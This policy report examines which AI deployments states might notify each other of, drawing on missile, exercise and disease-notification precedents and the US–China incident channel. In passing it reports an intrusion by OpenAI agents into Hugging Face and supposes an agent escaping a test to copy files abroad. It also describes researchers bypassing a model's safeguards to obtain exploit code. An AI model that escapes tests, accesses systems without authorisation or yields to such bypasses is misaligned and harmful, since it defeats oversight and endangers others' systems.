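# Which AI deployments should states notify to each other? Public releases, open weights, internal use and updates

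## What a notification is, and what states have agreed so far on AI

A notification is a message from one government to another that a defined event will happen or has happened. States have sent each other notifications of missile launches and large military exercises for decades. As of late November 2026, no known agreement requires a state to tell another before it, or a company on its soil, puts an AI model into use. A few researchers have proposed such a duty, and the United States and China have agreed on something close to it, a channel for AI incidents.

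The systems at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A model consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the model on huge quantities of data, measuring the error in its output and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this process uses. One very large training run gives the model its general ability, and further training, called post-training, then shapes its behaviour and skills. Anyone who has the finished weights can run and alter the model.

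Deployment means putting a trained model to use for real work. It may follow training by days or months, and a rule that covers one does not automatically cover the other. The difference matters to foreign governments because training ends with a file on a developer's computers, and most of the effects another country might feel begin when somebody runs that file at scale.

Diplomats treat notification as a confidence-building measure, a step that reduces mistrust and misreading between states without limiting what they may build. The standard example is the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963. Ruhl (2024) recounts in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* that, before the hotline, Soviet diplomats in Washington gave urgent messages to a telegraph runner and could only hope that he went straight to the office. The hotline gave each side a faster way to learn what the other was doing,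 though it removed no warheads, and leaders used it during later crises, including the Six Day War.

A notification agreement needs a notifiable event, a trigger and a lead time. For example, two states might promise to announce, ten days ahead, any public release of a model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The event is the release, and the lead time is ten days. Most of the difficulty lies in the trigger, the test that decides whether a given release counts, which in this example is the compute figure.

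A state that notifies another does not need its consent. The receiving government may complain or ask questions, but the sender can go ahead on the planned day. Rival states that would never give each other a veto over their technology might therefore accept a duty to inform each other.

Accident reports differ from advance notifications, since nobody can give ten days' warning of an accident. The US–Soviet Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 covered hotline communication about accidents with nuclear weapons and, as Ruhl points out, warnings of planned missile launches. The same hotline can carry both kinds of message, but the duties to send them are separate, and creating one does not create the other.

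A company's filing with its own government is also not a notification, because the information stays inside one state. A 2023 US executive order required companies to give the government such warnings, and in June 2024 Ruhl cited it as a precedent for notice between states. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Domestic filings still matter for notification between states, because private companies build most frontier models and a government can pass on only what it knows.

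### The US–China incident channel

American and Chinese officials have been considering an emergency line for AI since 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the talks that followed in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as close to theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials see a "trap" in any American initiative that would restrict a capability. The two governments nevertheless agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. That agreement limits how they use AI but does not commit either government to notify the other of anything.

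The idea of a line came back in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed both governments because it was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. At a summit in Beijing in May, the two sides agreed to a new round of AI safety talks, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. China's commerce ministry then called a session at the September trade consultations the first dialogue on AI under that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

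Those preparatory talks included a proposed mechanism for notifying the other side of serious AI safety incidents, according to the Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos, which relayed the South China Morning Post's reporting in *AS dan Tiongkok Siapkan Jalur Peringatan AI untuk Cegah Krisis* (2026). A Hungarian report, Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026), gave the threshold under discussion as incidents that reach the level of national security.

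After their Washington summit in late September, the leaders announced a "communication channel" rather than a notification mechanism. The change in wording may mean nothing, but a notification mechanism suggests that someone has to send something, while a channel can go unused without anyone breaking a promise.

Each government published its own account. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP article in The Straits Times, quotes the Chinese foreign ministry. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet.

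| | Chinese foreign ministry | White House |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | AI | "super intelligence" or SI |
| Forum | China-US AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Subject | risks and benefits related to AI | risks and benefits related to SI |
| Next meeting | in November | by November |
| Line between the capitals | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" |

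The two sides' accounts match in substance but use different terms. The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", while the Chinese ministry went on writing "AI". In official American usage, the new term now covers the whole field. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the older term. Elsewhere, superintelligence usually means a machine that far surpasses human beings. If a later agreement used the word without defining it, one party could argue in good faith that it covered none of today's models.

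Neither published wording is a treaty text. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, reports that the summit closed without a formal AI agreement. The paper was written before the White House released its fact sheet late that night, but the fact sheet, as reported, records only a political undertaking.

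Nobody outside the two governments appears to know what counts as an "incident", and the governments may not have decided either. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the line or what kinds of notifications each side would give. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder whom AFP consulted, asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end.

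The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differed on which incidents the channel would cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected it to be used when an autonomous agent, a model that carries out tasks online by itself, gains unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Recent events had drawn attention to that risk, above all the intrusion by OpenAI agents into the Hugging Face platform in July. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had in mind serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson included accidents and unexpected behaviour during research, as well as deliberate attacks using AI.

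These readings cover different incidents. If an agent escaped from a test in one country and copied files from a server in the other without breaking anything, Triolo's version of the trigger would cover it, and Sisson's most likely would too. Under Chan's version, the two governments might never speak about it, although a hotline is supposed to help explain intrusions that look like espionage.

Triolo also said that both governments would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious events before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other. This precondition applies well beyond incidents. He added that the line would need technical staff, and that whether it survived tense periods would depend on how well each side protected sensitive information.

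Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led the preparatory talks for the American side, said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This exchange is the closest that the official record comes to the release of a model, but it falls well short of notification, because a government can explain in detail how its laboratories test models without disclosing that one is about to be released.

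Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The account does not mention the channel or deployments. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported differences between the two leaders, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

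One outlet, BigGo Finance, reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The guardrails do not appear in the Chinese account, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The claim of an agreement on guardrails deserves little weight until one of the governments publishes a text.

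Bessent gave CNBC a more specific description, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that the technology should not act autonomously in major military actions. Like the Peru accord, this concerns how a state uses AI. Neither Rediff's report nor Xinhua's account gives a starting date for the incident channel. The two leaders' next chance to take the matter further is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they are expected to meet, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

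The United States and China have agreed to talk when something goes wrong. If a company releases a powerful model as planned and nothing goes wrong, that is not an incident under any of the readings above, and neither government has undertaken to tell the other about it. They could later add a clause to cover planned events on the same line, much as the 1971 agreement covered missile launches as well as accidents.

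### Proposals that go further

Researchers were listing possible confidence-building measures for AI well before the September summit. In 2023, participants in a workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California identified crisis hotlines, incident sharing, model and system cards, markers that show where content came from, joint testing exercises, and the sharing of datasets and evaluations. System cards come nearest to a notice of deployment. In them, a developer describes a new model's abilities, limits and test results, usually on the day of release. But a company writes its card for the public, chooses which models get one, and doesn't have to tell any foreign government in advance. System cards therefore suggest what information a notification might contain, but not which event should trigger one.

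A 2024 study by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) examines confidence-building measures for AI among many states rather than just two. It covers international security in general and treats information exchange among states as a central tool. To turn that exchange into a duty to notify, a drafter would still have to define the triggering event, the threshold and the lead time, and agreement on all three gets harder as the number of parties grows.

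Ruhl, a researcher at the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, suggests an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" modelled on the 1971 agreement, with clauses under which each side would tell the other about major AI training runs or the deployment of new AI-enabled military systems. He gives no figure for "major". A drafter would need one, but figures in this field quickly go out of date, and Ruhl also asks that any measure be "future proof", so that it does not rest on capabilities that will be relevant for only a few months.

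His choice of events also has gaps. Notice of a training run comes before anyone, even the developer, knows exactly what the model will be able to do, and it doesn't indicate when or whether the model will go into use. The military clause depends on the words "new" and "AI-enabled", and read literally it would cover an old radar whose maker has added a small learned component. Neither clause covers a civilian model once its training is over, even if it reaches hundreds of millions of people.

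Ruhl's best argument for notification may be one he makes about hotlines. The United States and China have had a hotline between leaders since 1998 and a military one since 2008, but Chinese officials have at times not answered, as during the balloon crisis of 2023. Ruhl concludes that a channel is of little use unless both sides are in the habit of using it. Planned deployments are frequent and happen in quiet times, so notices about them would give states regular practice in using the channel, which rare emergencies cannot. But a state that doesn't answer a hotline in a crisis may be just as slow with routine notices.

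The proposal that goes furthest is an international agreement drafted in 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Its purpose is much larger than that of the other proposals: to prevent anyone from building superintelligence prematurely. As a step towards that goal, the United States and China would notify each other in advance of deployments above agreed thresholds, starting in the agreement's second stage. This is the only one of these proposals that would require notice of AI model deployments in general, including civilian ones.

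The formula "deployments above agreed thresholds" leaves negotiators with the hard task of deciding what the thresholds measure and what counts as a deployment. They could base the thresholds on training compute, scores on tests of dangerous skills or numbers of users, and each choice would cover a different set of models. Their definition of deployment would determine which events in a model's history require notification. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March. In April it starts using thousands of copies for its own research, which no outsider can detect. In June it opens the model to paying customers but keeps the weights on its own servers. In September it retrains the model, which becomes markedly better at finding software flaws but keeps the same name and price. The following January it posts the weights online for anyone to download, after which it can no longer withdraw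 them.

A foreign government might want to know about any of these events, for different reasons. The first, in April, is internal deployment, when the developer uses a model for its own real work rather than just training or testing it. The June event is a public release, which gives outsiders access to a model while the developer keeps the weights. The September event is a change to a model already in use, and the January event is open-weight publication.

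## How older agreements define the event that must be notified

Drafters who wanted to require states to notify each other of any of those four events could borrow from several decades of older agreements. They would have to decide which event the duty covers, how large it must be, which moment in its course counts, how far ahead states must give notice, what the notice contains and which cases are exempt. Agreements on missiles, military exercises and disease outbreaks settle these points in very different ways, and some have worked much better over time than others.

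### Missile launches

A missile test can look like an attack. Maloney (2024), in *Pursuing A Missile Pre-Launch Notification Agreement with China as a Risk Reduction Measure*, recalls that the Soviet Union test-launched four missiles from submarines in 1980, and that the American early-warning system projected that one of them was heading towards the United States. Officials held an emergency conference to assess the threat. She cites an estimate that they would have about two minutes to work out whether such an attack was real.

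The United States and the Soviet Union already had rules on announcing missile launches by then, but these covered only some launches. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* gives this history along with the text of the later treaty. The 1971 accidents agreement applied to launches that would leave a country's own territory in the direction of the other party. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement required warnings to ships and aircraft about hazards on the high seas, but a country could mark out a danger area without mentioning a missile. SALT II, a 1979 arms treaty that never came into force, would have added some launches of land-based intercontinental missiles but none from submarines.

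Each of these rules attached a condition to the launch, such as its direction or where the missile would fly. The agreement Washington and Moscow signed on 31 May 1988 dropped the conditions. Each party must notify the other, at least 24 hours ahead, of "any launch of a strategic ballistic missile", meaning an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The agreement has no numerical threshold, because the duty to notify depends on the type of missile and applies even to a single launch.

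Each side must give notice of the launch itself, but doesn't have to report moving or fuelling a missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the re-entry vehicles, the parts that carry the warheads, should come down. This is little more than a radar crew needs. For a launch at sea, the notice names a body of water or a quadrant covering roughly a quarter of an ocean, which doesn't reveal the submarine's position. The sender also decides how large an impact area to report.

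A notice stays valid for four days from the date it gives. If the sender postpones the launch within those days or cancels it, it does not have to send a second notice. The other side may therefore wait for a launch that never comes, which does little harm. The notices are useful because each side announces every strategic launch, so an unannounced one would be a real reason for alarm.

The agreement has lasted unusually well. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study of launch notices, found no reported disruption since 1988. Russia says it kept sending notices after February 2023, when it stopped implementing New START, the last treaty that limited both countries' nuclear arsenals. The study infers from the absence of public accusations that both sides have kept sending them since New START expired in February 2026. This is weak evidence, because most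 information about compliance is confidential.

Russia gave notice in November 2024 before it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia had no duty to do so because the missile was of intermediate range, but that an automatic warning went out half an hour before the launch. When an agreement requires notice only for certain types of object, states can choose whether to give notice of similar types it doesn't cover.

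The 2005 agreement between India and Pakistan has a similar gap. It requires 72 hours' notice before a five-day window in which either country will test a surface-to-surface ballistic missile, but it doesn't cover cruise missiles or accidental launches. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which crashed after flying more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace. As Alberque and colleagues recount, India didn't use its hotlines and acknowledged the launch at a press conference 48 hours later.

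Two broader American-Russian schemes, both signed in 2000, never came into operation. One would have covered all space launches and every ballistic missile that flew farther and higher than 500 kilometres, and would have required a second notice within 48 hours after the event. The other would have set up a joint centre in Moscow for early-warning data. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two states last, while broad and intrusive systems often fail. Their account suggests that breadth was only part of the problem, since the talks also broke down over missile defence, funding, liability and tax. A narrow definition of the event that must be notified gives the parties less to dispute, but an agreement can still fail because of other disagreements.

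### Military exercises

A launch takes minutes, but a military exercise builds up over weeks as units arrive, and only its size separates a routine exercise from a major one. An exercise can also hide preparations for an invasion, so 35 states agreed in Helsinki in 1975 to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. Later texts lowered the troop threshold and lengthened the notice period. The latest full version is the *Vienna Document 2011* of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include the United States, Russia and nearly all European states. The OSCE describes its commitments as politically binding, so a state that ignores them does not break the law.

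Under this document, a state must give at least 42 days' notice of an exercise that involves 9,000 troops or more. It must also give notice, regardless of troop numbers, if the exercise brings together at least 250 battle tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy artillery pieces. For a parachute drop or an amphibious landing, the threshold is 3,000 troops. If an exercise reaches 13,000 troops, the state must also let other states observe it. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) reports a proposal to lower the thresholds again so that the rules would reflect modern warfare.

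The long lead time makes sense because a foreign ministry needs weeks to choose observers and arrange their travel, whereas a radar crew can use a launch notice as soon as it arrives. The 1989 American-Soviet agreement on strategic exercises falls in between, requiring each side to give 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year that involves heavy bombers.

The Vienna Document makes an exception for exercises that commanders call without warning the troops. Six weeks' notice would spoil a test of whether units can react at once, so the organiser sends the notice when the troops start. It need not invite observers unless the activity lasts longer than 72 hours. The exception is very broad, and it is very hard for outsiders to tell whether commanders really kept the date from their troops. In late February 2014, while its forces were taking control of Crimea, Russia began a surprise inspection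 that by its own count involved about 150,000 troops. By 2020 both Russia and NATO were holding more of these snap exercises, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*.

The numerical threshold caused a separate dispute over Zapad 2017, an exercise that Russia and Belarus held that September. The two governments announced about 12,700 troops, about 7,200 Belarusian and 5,500 Russian. This put the exercise well above the threshold for notification but 300 troops below the threshold for observers. Western governments did not believe the figure. Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's defence minister, spoke of more than 100,000 troops, and other Western estimates were lower but still several times the announced number. Western governments accused Russia of dividing one very large exercise into several simultaneous smaller ones and declaring only the part called Zapad.

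Russia's defence ministry rejected this, saying that the exercise was defensive and stayed within the limits of the Vienna Document, and that the figure of 100,000 was baseless. It described other drills in Russia that month as separate exercises with their own purposes. Russian officials could also point out that Belarus had given notice and invited observers from several countries, although NATO complained that the visits offered fell short of full observation under the document.

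Both sides may have counted correctly. The document counts troops who take part in the same exercise under a "single operational command". Counting every unit active in western Russia that September gives a much larger total than counting only the units under Zapad's command. To check the declared figure, outsiders would have needed to know who commanded each unit. Observers might have found out, but Russia didn't have to invite them because it declared fewer than 13,000 troops. A figure so close to the threshold is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that anyone split the exercise. A developer could similarly stay below a notification threshold by splitting one large model upgrade into many small ones.

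In 2012 and 2013 the OSCE states agreed on a partial remedy. A state that holds no exercise above the notification thresholds in a given year announces a major exercise below them instead. States therefore still send notices in years without large exercises, but the agreement leaves open how to decide whether two exercises should count as one.

### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations of 2005 require notice after an event has begun, because epidemics are not planned. Under Article 6, in the text given by the Council of the European Union, a state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing the information about an event on its territory. The 24 hours run from the assessment, not the first infection, so a slow assessment would delay the notice. But the Regulations also require states to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours.

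Annex 2 sets the trigger, and it combines two methods. For four diseases, a single case is enough: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For other events, including those of unknown cause, officials go through four questions, which *Global Public Health Security* sets out:

- Does the event have a serious effect on people's health?
- Is it unusual, or did nobody expect it?
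- Is there a real danger that it will cross borders?
- Is there a real danger that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

A state must notify if the answer to at least two of these questions is yes. The earlier regulations covered only three diseases. A list is easy to apply, but its drafters can include only the dangers they already know about, and SARS was unknown until a few years before it was added to the current list. The questions are meant to catch diseases that are still unfamiliar when the list is written.

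Questions of this kind leave a lot to judgement. Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) measured how much in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, using 175 past outbreaks and similar events. One investigator applied the four questions to each event, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts who had not seen the investigator's answers then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern, and picked out 46.

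The questions flagged 44 of the 46 events that turned out to matter internationally, a sensitivity of 95.6 per cent. They also flagged 80 of the 129 that did not, so the specificity, the share of such events correctly left out, was only 38 per cent. Nearly two out of three notices would have been false alarms. The investigator and the experts agreed on travel and trade restrictions in 96 per cent of cases and on international spread in 81 per cent. They agreed on whether an event was unusual in 58 per cent of cases and on whether it was serious in just under 50 per cent.

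The experiment probably makes the questions look worse than they are in practice. The investigator applied them rigidly to every event, whereas a health ministry would rule out the obviously minor events before using the form. Edelstein and colleagues also consider the false alarms acceptable as long as there are few of them, because missing a dangerous epidemic is far worse than reading an unnecessary report. WHO has professional staff to sort the reports, but a rival government that received 80 needless warnings about another country's AI models might stop reading them or see a threat in each one.

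The result matters for AI because AI proposals rely on words much like "serious" and "unusual". A duty to notify "major" deployments, with no further definition, would require officials to make the kind of judgement on which the health experts and the investigator agreed least. Examples or measurable signs could narrow that judgement, and Edelstein and colleagues recommend them for the first two questions. Narrower wording would have a drawback, because loose wording also lets the Regulations cover a disease that nobody has seen before.

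Officials may have a reason to keep quiet even when they can answer a question accurately, because the state that reports an event is the one that suffers any trade or travel restrictions that follow. The study could not reproduce these political and economic motives. A government that feared new export controls on chips would have similar motives to keep quiet about its AI companies.

### What makes a trigger workable

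These cases suggest five properties that a notifiable event should have. It should be discrete, so that both sides can tell whether and when it happened. A missile launch easily meets this condition, but it can be difficult to say where one exercise ends and another begins, as in the argument over Zapad. The notifier should also know of the event in advance. Otherwise it can only report afterwards, as with outbreaks or the incidents for which the United States and China are setting up their channel.

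The event should be rare enough that someone can read every notice. In 1988 the White House noted that the United States and the Soviet Union launched strategic missiles "from time to time" for testing and training (Reagan Library, 1988), and an office can handle that number of notices. If an event is common, the threshold has to filter out most cases, and the agreement then depends on how well the threshold does this.

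A notice is also worth sending only if the event bears on the recipient's security. Russia and China's 2009 agreement applies this condition by covering only ballistic missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres that are launched in the direction of the other country. The condition excludes irrelevant launches, but it restores the kind of exception that the Americans and Soviets had removed in 1988. Finally, the event should be hard to split into parts that each fall below the threshold for notification. A missile launch cannot be split this way, but an army can hold two smaller exercises instead of one large one, and a developer can release two smaller updates.

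Agreed terms help with all five. Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, cites a precedent from cyber security. In 2013 the OSCE states acknowledged that a lack of common terms could cause misunderstandings, and they agreed on voluntary steps to share lists of their national terminology. The United States and China have not settled on a name for the technology, so sharing lists of this kind might be a sensible place to start.

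The four AI events have these properties to very different degrees. The entries below are initial judgements, made before examining the cases in detail.

| | Discrete | Known in advance | Rare enough to read | Relevant to the recipient | Hard to split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Mostly, though access may widen in stages | Yes, to the developer | With a high threshold | For the most capable models | Partly |
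| Open-weight publication | Yes | Yes, to the developer | With a high threshold | For the most capable models, and permanently | Mostly |
| Internal deployment | No, use can grow gradually | Yes, to the developer | Probably, as few developers qualify | Possibly very, but outsiders can't see it | No |
| Change to a model in use | Each update is, but gradual drift is not | Yes, to the developer | No | Depends on the change | No |

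Publishing open weights most resembles a missile launch, and changing a model already in use resembles it least. In every case, the developer knows in advance, but the duty to notify would fall on a government. The agreements of 1988 and 2011 did not have to deal with this mismatch, because states own their missiles and command their armies.

Space launches are a closer precedent. The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary 2002 code with more than 140 subscribing states, asks for advance notice of space launches as well as missile tests. Private companies now carry out many of these launches, but in the United States a company needs a government licence to launch a rocket, so officials learn the date before they have to notify other states. A similar licence or reporting rule for AI models would meet the precondition that Triolo named for incidents.

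## Public release

In a public release, the developer keeps the weights, and outside users send requests over the internet to a model running on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. The developer can watch for misuse, add restrictions later or switch the model off. Developers tend to open a model to one group after another, although news reports usually give a single launch date. The drafters of an agreement would therefore have to choose which opening counts as the release.

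### The stages of a release

The first outsiders to use a new model are often testers, who look for dangerous abilities and try to get around the safeguards. The developer may then pick a small group of trusted partners to use the model for real work. A limited preview extends access to more customers, still by invitation. The developer then sells access to subscribers and to programmers, who connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API). At general availability, anyone in a country where the developer offers the model can sign up and use it. The developer may later add other countries and cloud services. A developer can skip stages or run two at once.

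On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. The US government intervened three days later, and access changed several times in the following weeks.

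| Date in 2026 | Who had access |
|---|---|
| Weeks before 9 June | Testers from the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations |
| 9 June | Customers in general (Fable 5) and a few Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | No customers |
| 26 June | A set of US organisations, with government approval (Mythos 5) |
| 1 July | Users worldwide, through Anthropic's own services (Fable 5) |
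| After 1 July | Customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, as Anthropic planned it (Fable 5) |

A drafter could date this release in several ways. If any use by an outsider counts, the release began with the testing, weeks before 9 June. If only use for real work counts, it began on 9 June. If only general sale counts, Fable 5 was released on 9 June but Mythos 5 has no release date, although it is the same model with fewer safeguards. The drafter would also have to decide whether the return of Fable 5 on 1 July was a second release or the end of an interruption.

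OpenAI's launches raise the same difficulty. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 Sol model as a preview to selected partners and planned to make it more widely available later. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September 2026. If an agreement didn't define "release", one government could date the release from the preview and another from general availability, and the second would appear to send its notices late.

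The two most plausible events for states to notify are an outsider's first use of a model for real work and its general sale. First use comes earlier and includes models that developers consider too dangerous to sell. But the partners for such a model may include government agencies, as they did in Glasswing, and a state will be reluctant to tell a rival when its agencies receive a new tool for finding security flaws. General sale is easier to agree on because the developer is about to announce it anyway. It also matters more to most foreign governments, since criminals and other states' hackers can try to sign up from that day. However, a rule based on general sale would not cover Mythos 5 at all.

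### The moments that existing rules use

Four sets of rules already require or invite developers to inform someone before or at release. None provides for notification between states, but each solves the timing problem in a way that a drafter could copy.

| Rule | What starts the duty | Timing | Recipient | Binding on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, reached or foreseen | Within two weeks | European Commission | Yes |
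| California's SB 53 | Deployment of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Before or at deployment | The public | Yes |
| US order of 2 June 2026 | Designation after classified tests of cyber abilities | Up to 30 days of access before wider release | US government | No |
| China's filing system | Planned release of a model | Before release | Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes |

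The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52(1), the developer must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" once the model meets this criterion or the developer knows that it will. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that developers should estimate the total before the large training run starts, because they reserve computing power in advance. An estimate above the threshold starts the two-week period.

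The notice must include the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the estimation method. It doesn't have to include a launch date. A developer might send it in January for a model that goes on sale in September, so the EU rule gives long warning of a large model but almost no information about when people will be able to use it.

The Act sets the date of release in a separate definition. A developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available on the Union market. The European Commission lists ways to do this, including through an API, a cloud service, a chatbot on a website or a phone app. Later channels do not create a second date, which solves most of the problem with staged releases. But a launch in the United States alone does not count, however many people use the model there.

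These duties also apply to companies outside the Union that sell there. A Californian developer therefore has to tell a foreign public authority about a large model, possibly before training it. This is the closest existing practice to international notification, though a company sends the notice and the US government is not involved. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

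California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, ties its rule to a model's launch. The statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deployment as letting an outside party use, modify or copy a frontier model or combine it with other software. Access that mainly serves to develop or evaluate the model does not count. By this definition, the release of Mythos 5 to partners was deployment, assuming that model exceeds the compute threshold, but the government testing of Fable 5 was not. A preview in which customers both use the model and report its faults might or might not count as deployment.

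The developer must publish a report on its website before or at deployment. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and passages that bear on cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must keep the full version for five years. Because developers can publish on launch day, a foreign government may get no advance notice.

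The federal government chose a different approach in an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to attack computer systems (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The order expressly rules out any reading that would create a compulsory licence.

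Commentators disagree about which release the 30 days come before. Davis Wright Tremaine places them before the release to other trusted partners, whereas JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* places them before the public release. If partners use a model for two months before it goes on sale, the 30 days fall two months earlier on the first reading than on the second. The account by Levi and colleagues fits the first reading better, because they describe a narrow release to partners after the government gets access.

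The classified threshold also makes this order harder to use as a template for an agreement between states. A foreign government would not know which test score makes a model "covered", so it could not check whether a given launch required a notice. The EU and Californian thresholds are public, although outsiders can only estimate the compute used to train a particular model.

Before releasing a model in China, companies run a series of tests, submit the results to the Cyberspace Administration and give officials accounts and API access to test the model themselves, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment in the ChinaTalk interview *China’s Mythos Moment*. He says companies have not historically had to hand over the weights. In 2023 they held back releases for three to six months while officials wrote the rules and worked through the first approvals. Sheehan says those approvals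 were essentially licences and have since become more like registration.

Most of the tests concern political and social content, and the rules do not yet require tests of a model's ability to attack computer systems. Sheehan expects the regulator to add such tests, and it has already made one company, MiniMax, add safeguards against malicious code. The literature sometimes describes the Chinese approach as stricter. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on a licensing regime for certain AI systems. For notification, when officials learn of a launch matters more than whether the system is called licensing. Chinese officials routinely learn of a public launch before it happens, so their government could pass on the date without a new law. The US government depends on what companies volunteer, or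 on a Californian report that may appear on launch day.

### The American order in practice

The order gave agencies 60 days, until the start of August, to set up the tests and design the framework. The government intervened in two launches before that deadline.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that on 12 June the company received a directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

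Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* traces the directive to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access. The directive therefore did not rest on the new order. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

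Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws, in one case with code that showed how to exploit the flaw. In its defence, Anthropic said its own tests showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model tested could produce the same code. It nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

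The second intervention came before the launch. Ghaffary and Eastland report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 26 June that the company would limit GPT-5.6 Sol to a preview at the government's request, and that the administration approved the preview partners. OpenAI complied but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit.

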